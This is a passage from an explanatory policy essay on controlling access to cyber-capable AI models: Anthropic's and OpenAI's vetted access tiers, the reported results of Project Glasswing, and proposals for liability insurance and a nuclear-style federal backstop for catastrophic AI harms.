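The best example is in cybersecurity, where the same skill can help a defender fix a flaw or an attacker exploit it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and health care. It chose organizations for which an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

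Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that Glasswing and a second program for vetted security teams would become one program with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions:

| Tier | Permitted work | Controls the customer must confirm | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | No default limit |
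| Red Team | Simulated attacks that the system's owner has authorized | Also stronger logins, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also single sign-on and centrally managed devices | Up to 25 |

This is close to a deployer score with three passing grades. Who gets which version doesn't depend on a difference in the underlying model, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share the same one. The public version has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Customers get the restricted version only after Anthropic approves them.

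Applicants must also prove who they are and what they do. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, can submit a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, along with evidence of the testers' skills. Anthropic decides who gets access and can withdraw it at any time, but it reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. Export controls previously made Mythos 5 unavailable for a while, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations only after the government approved.

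Some of the controls in the table rely on the customer's word, as the Pentagon's contractor scores did. For example, Anthropic can't see from its own computers whether a company did its background checks. Other conditions are hard to fake because software enforces them, which an auditor who visits once a year can't do. For customers who use Anthropic's developer console, the software keeps access turned off until the key settings are right. If a customer exceeds its limit on users in the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access.

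Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. Customers need separate approval to use the program in each service or product they provide to others, and for now Anthropic doesn't accept products that let outsiders prompt the model.

OpenAI has a similar program. In June it was called *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and it is now part of a product line named Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue. The upper tier, Red, is for approved businesses, which need further approval to use the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber. Customers can't share their access with their own customers, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's published criteria are vaguer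 than Anthropic's, so an applicant would find it harder to predict the result.

### What the vetted programs have achieved

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that organizations in Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some of them. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) provides some outside support for a large effect. It counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

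Fixing the flaws has been much slower, at least in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of findings in that software. Of the 37,966 findings, Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and only 217, less than 0.6%, as fixed. Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

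These figures leave out most of the program. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can check only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly fix their own software. Still, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws has become easy, and most of the time now goes to checking and repairing them.

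These numbers don't measure whether the vetting works. That would require knowing how often approved customers misused a model or had their access stolen, and how many bad applicants the companies turned away. Even careful vetting leaves some risk when enough people have access. Glasswing's roughly 200 organizations are moving into the Specialized tier, where each can have up to 25 users, for a total of up to about 5,000. If each of 5,000 users had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or having it stolen, there would be a 39% chance of at least one such case in a given year.

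The companies also profit from the customers they approve, which is a milder version of the problem with auditors paid by the firms they audit. Their incentives are probably better than the Gujarat auditors' were, since a cyberattack using Mythos would badly damage Anthropic's reputation.

Vetted access also works only while every company with a similar model restricts it. On one test of cyber skills, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.1 at 61.7% and GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, although the two companies used different tasks. If the models are about equal, Anthropic's vetting already depends partly on OpenAI's. Once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, an applicant both companies rejected can download it.

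### Making developers buy insurance

If customer vetting fails, someone still has to pay for the damage. One proposal is to make companies insure themselves against harms they couldn't afford to pay for. If the small vendor had to carry $200 million of liability insurance, the insurer would expect to pay $200,000 a year in claims. If the premium depended on the risk, halving the risk would save the vendor about $100,000 a year, so the $50,000 control would now be worth buying.

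This works only if the insurer can tell whether each vendor has the control, and there are thousands of vendors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would therefore limit a mandate to a few leading AI developers and to catastrophes. He expects the biggest safety gains, as with fire insurance, where the harm falls on outsiders, especially in rare disasters. Trout works for AIUC, which didn't fund the research.

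He would like the developers to share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual like the nuclear utilities' NEIL. He would also bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to cover itself. With one, a developer could meet the requirement by moving money between its own accounts, and no outsider would have a reason to inspect the developer.

A specialized insurer would have only a few customers and might have no catastrophes to learn from. It would have to set premiums by judging each developer's engineering and management, so its work would resemble the audits of developers that Brundage and colleagues propose. If it judged poorly, the insurance mandate would compensate victims without making anyone safer.

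The amount of insurance coverage available is also limited. CSIS reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that would make an incident catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

### A federal backstop and the nuclear model

CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once. It would have several layers, like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. Under the Act, private insurance pays first, up to about $500 million per site. If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further damage.

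CSIS also cites the program Congress created after the September 11, 2001, attacks, in which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. In the example of the 1,000 deployers, insurers might pay the first $100 million of a $1 billion loss, a fund that developers pay into the next $400 million, and the government the rest.

A company that expects the government to pay for the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. Trout calls this "charity hazard". Charging developers in advance for this government backstop would help if the charge depended on their safety practices. A flat fee would raise money, but the safest developer would pay as much as the most careless one.

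Tran considers nuclear liability a useful source of ideas, including pooled compensation and strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove fault. But reactors are large, fixed in known places and run by licensed operators, and the United States has fewer than 100 of them, so it is usually clear which plant was responsible for an accident. With AI, the developer, the vendor and the victims may be in three different countries, and governments competing over the technology may not agree on a common fund. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite AI companies' private risks when AI, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good.

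Nuclear law also places the financial responsibility on the operator of the plant, not the company that designed the reactor. Applying the same rule to AI would make deployers pay. The rule is reasonable for a utility that owns a reactor, but a lamp shop couldn't contribute much to a $16 billion fund, which is one reason to put the duty on developers instead. For a downloaded model, however, the developer may have no income from its users and no way to stop them, and the person who caused the disaster may never have bought insurance.
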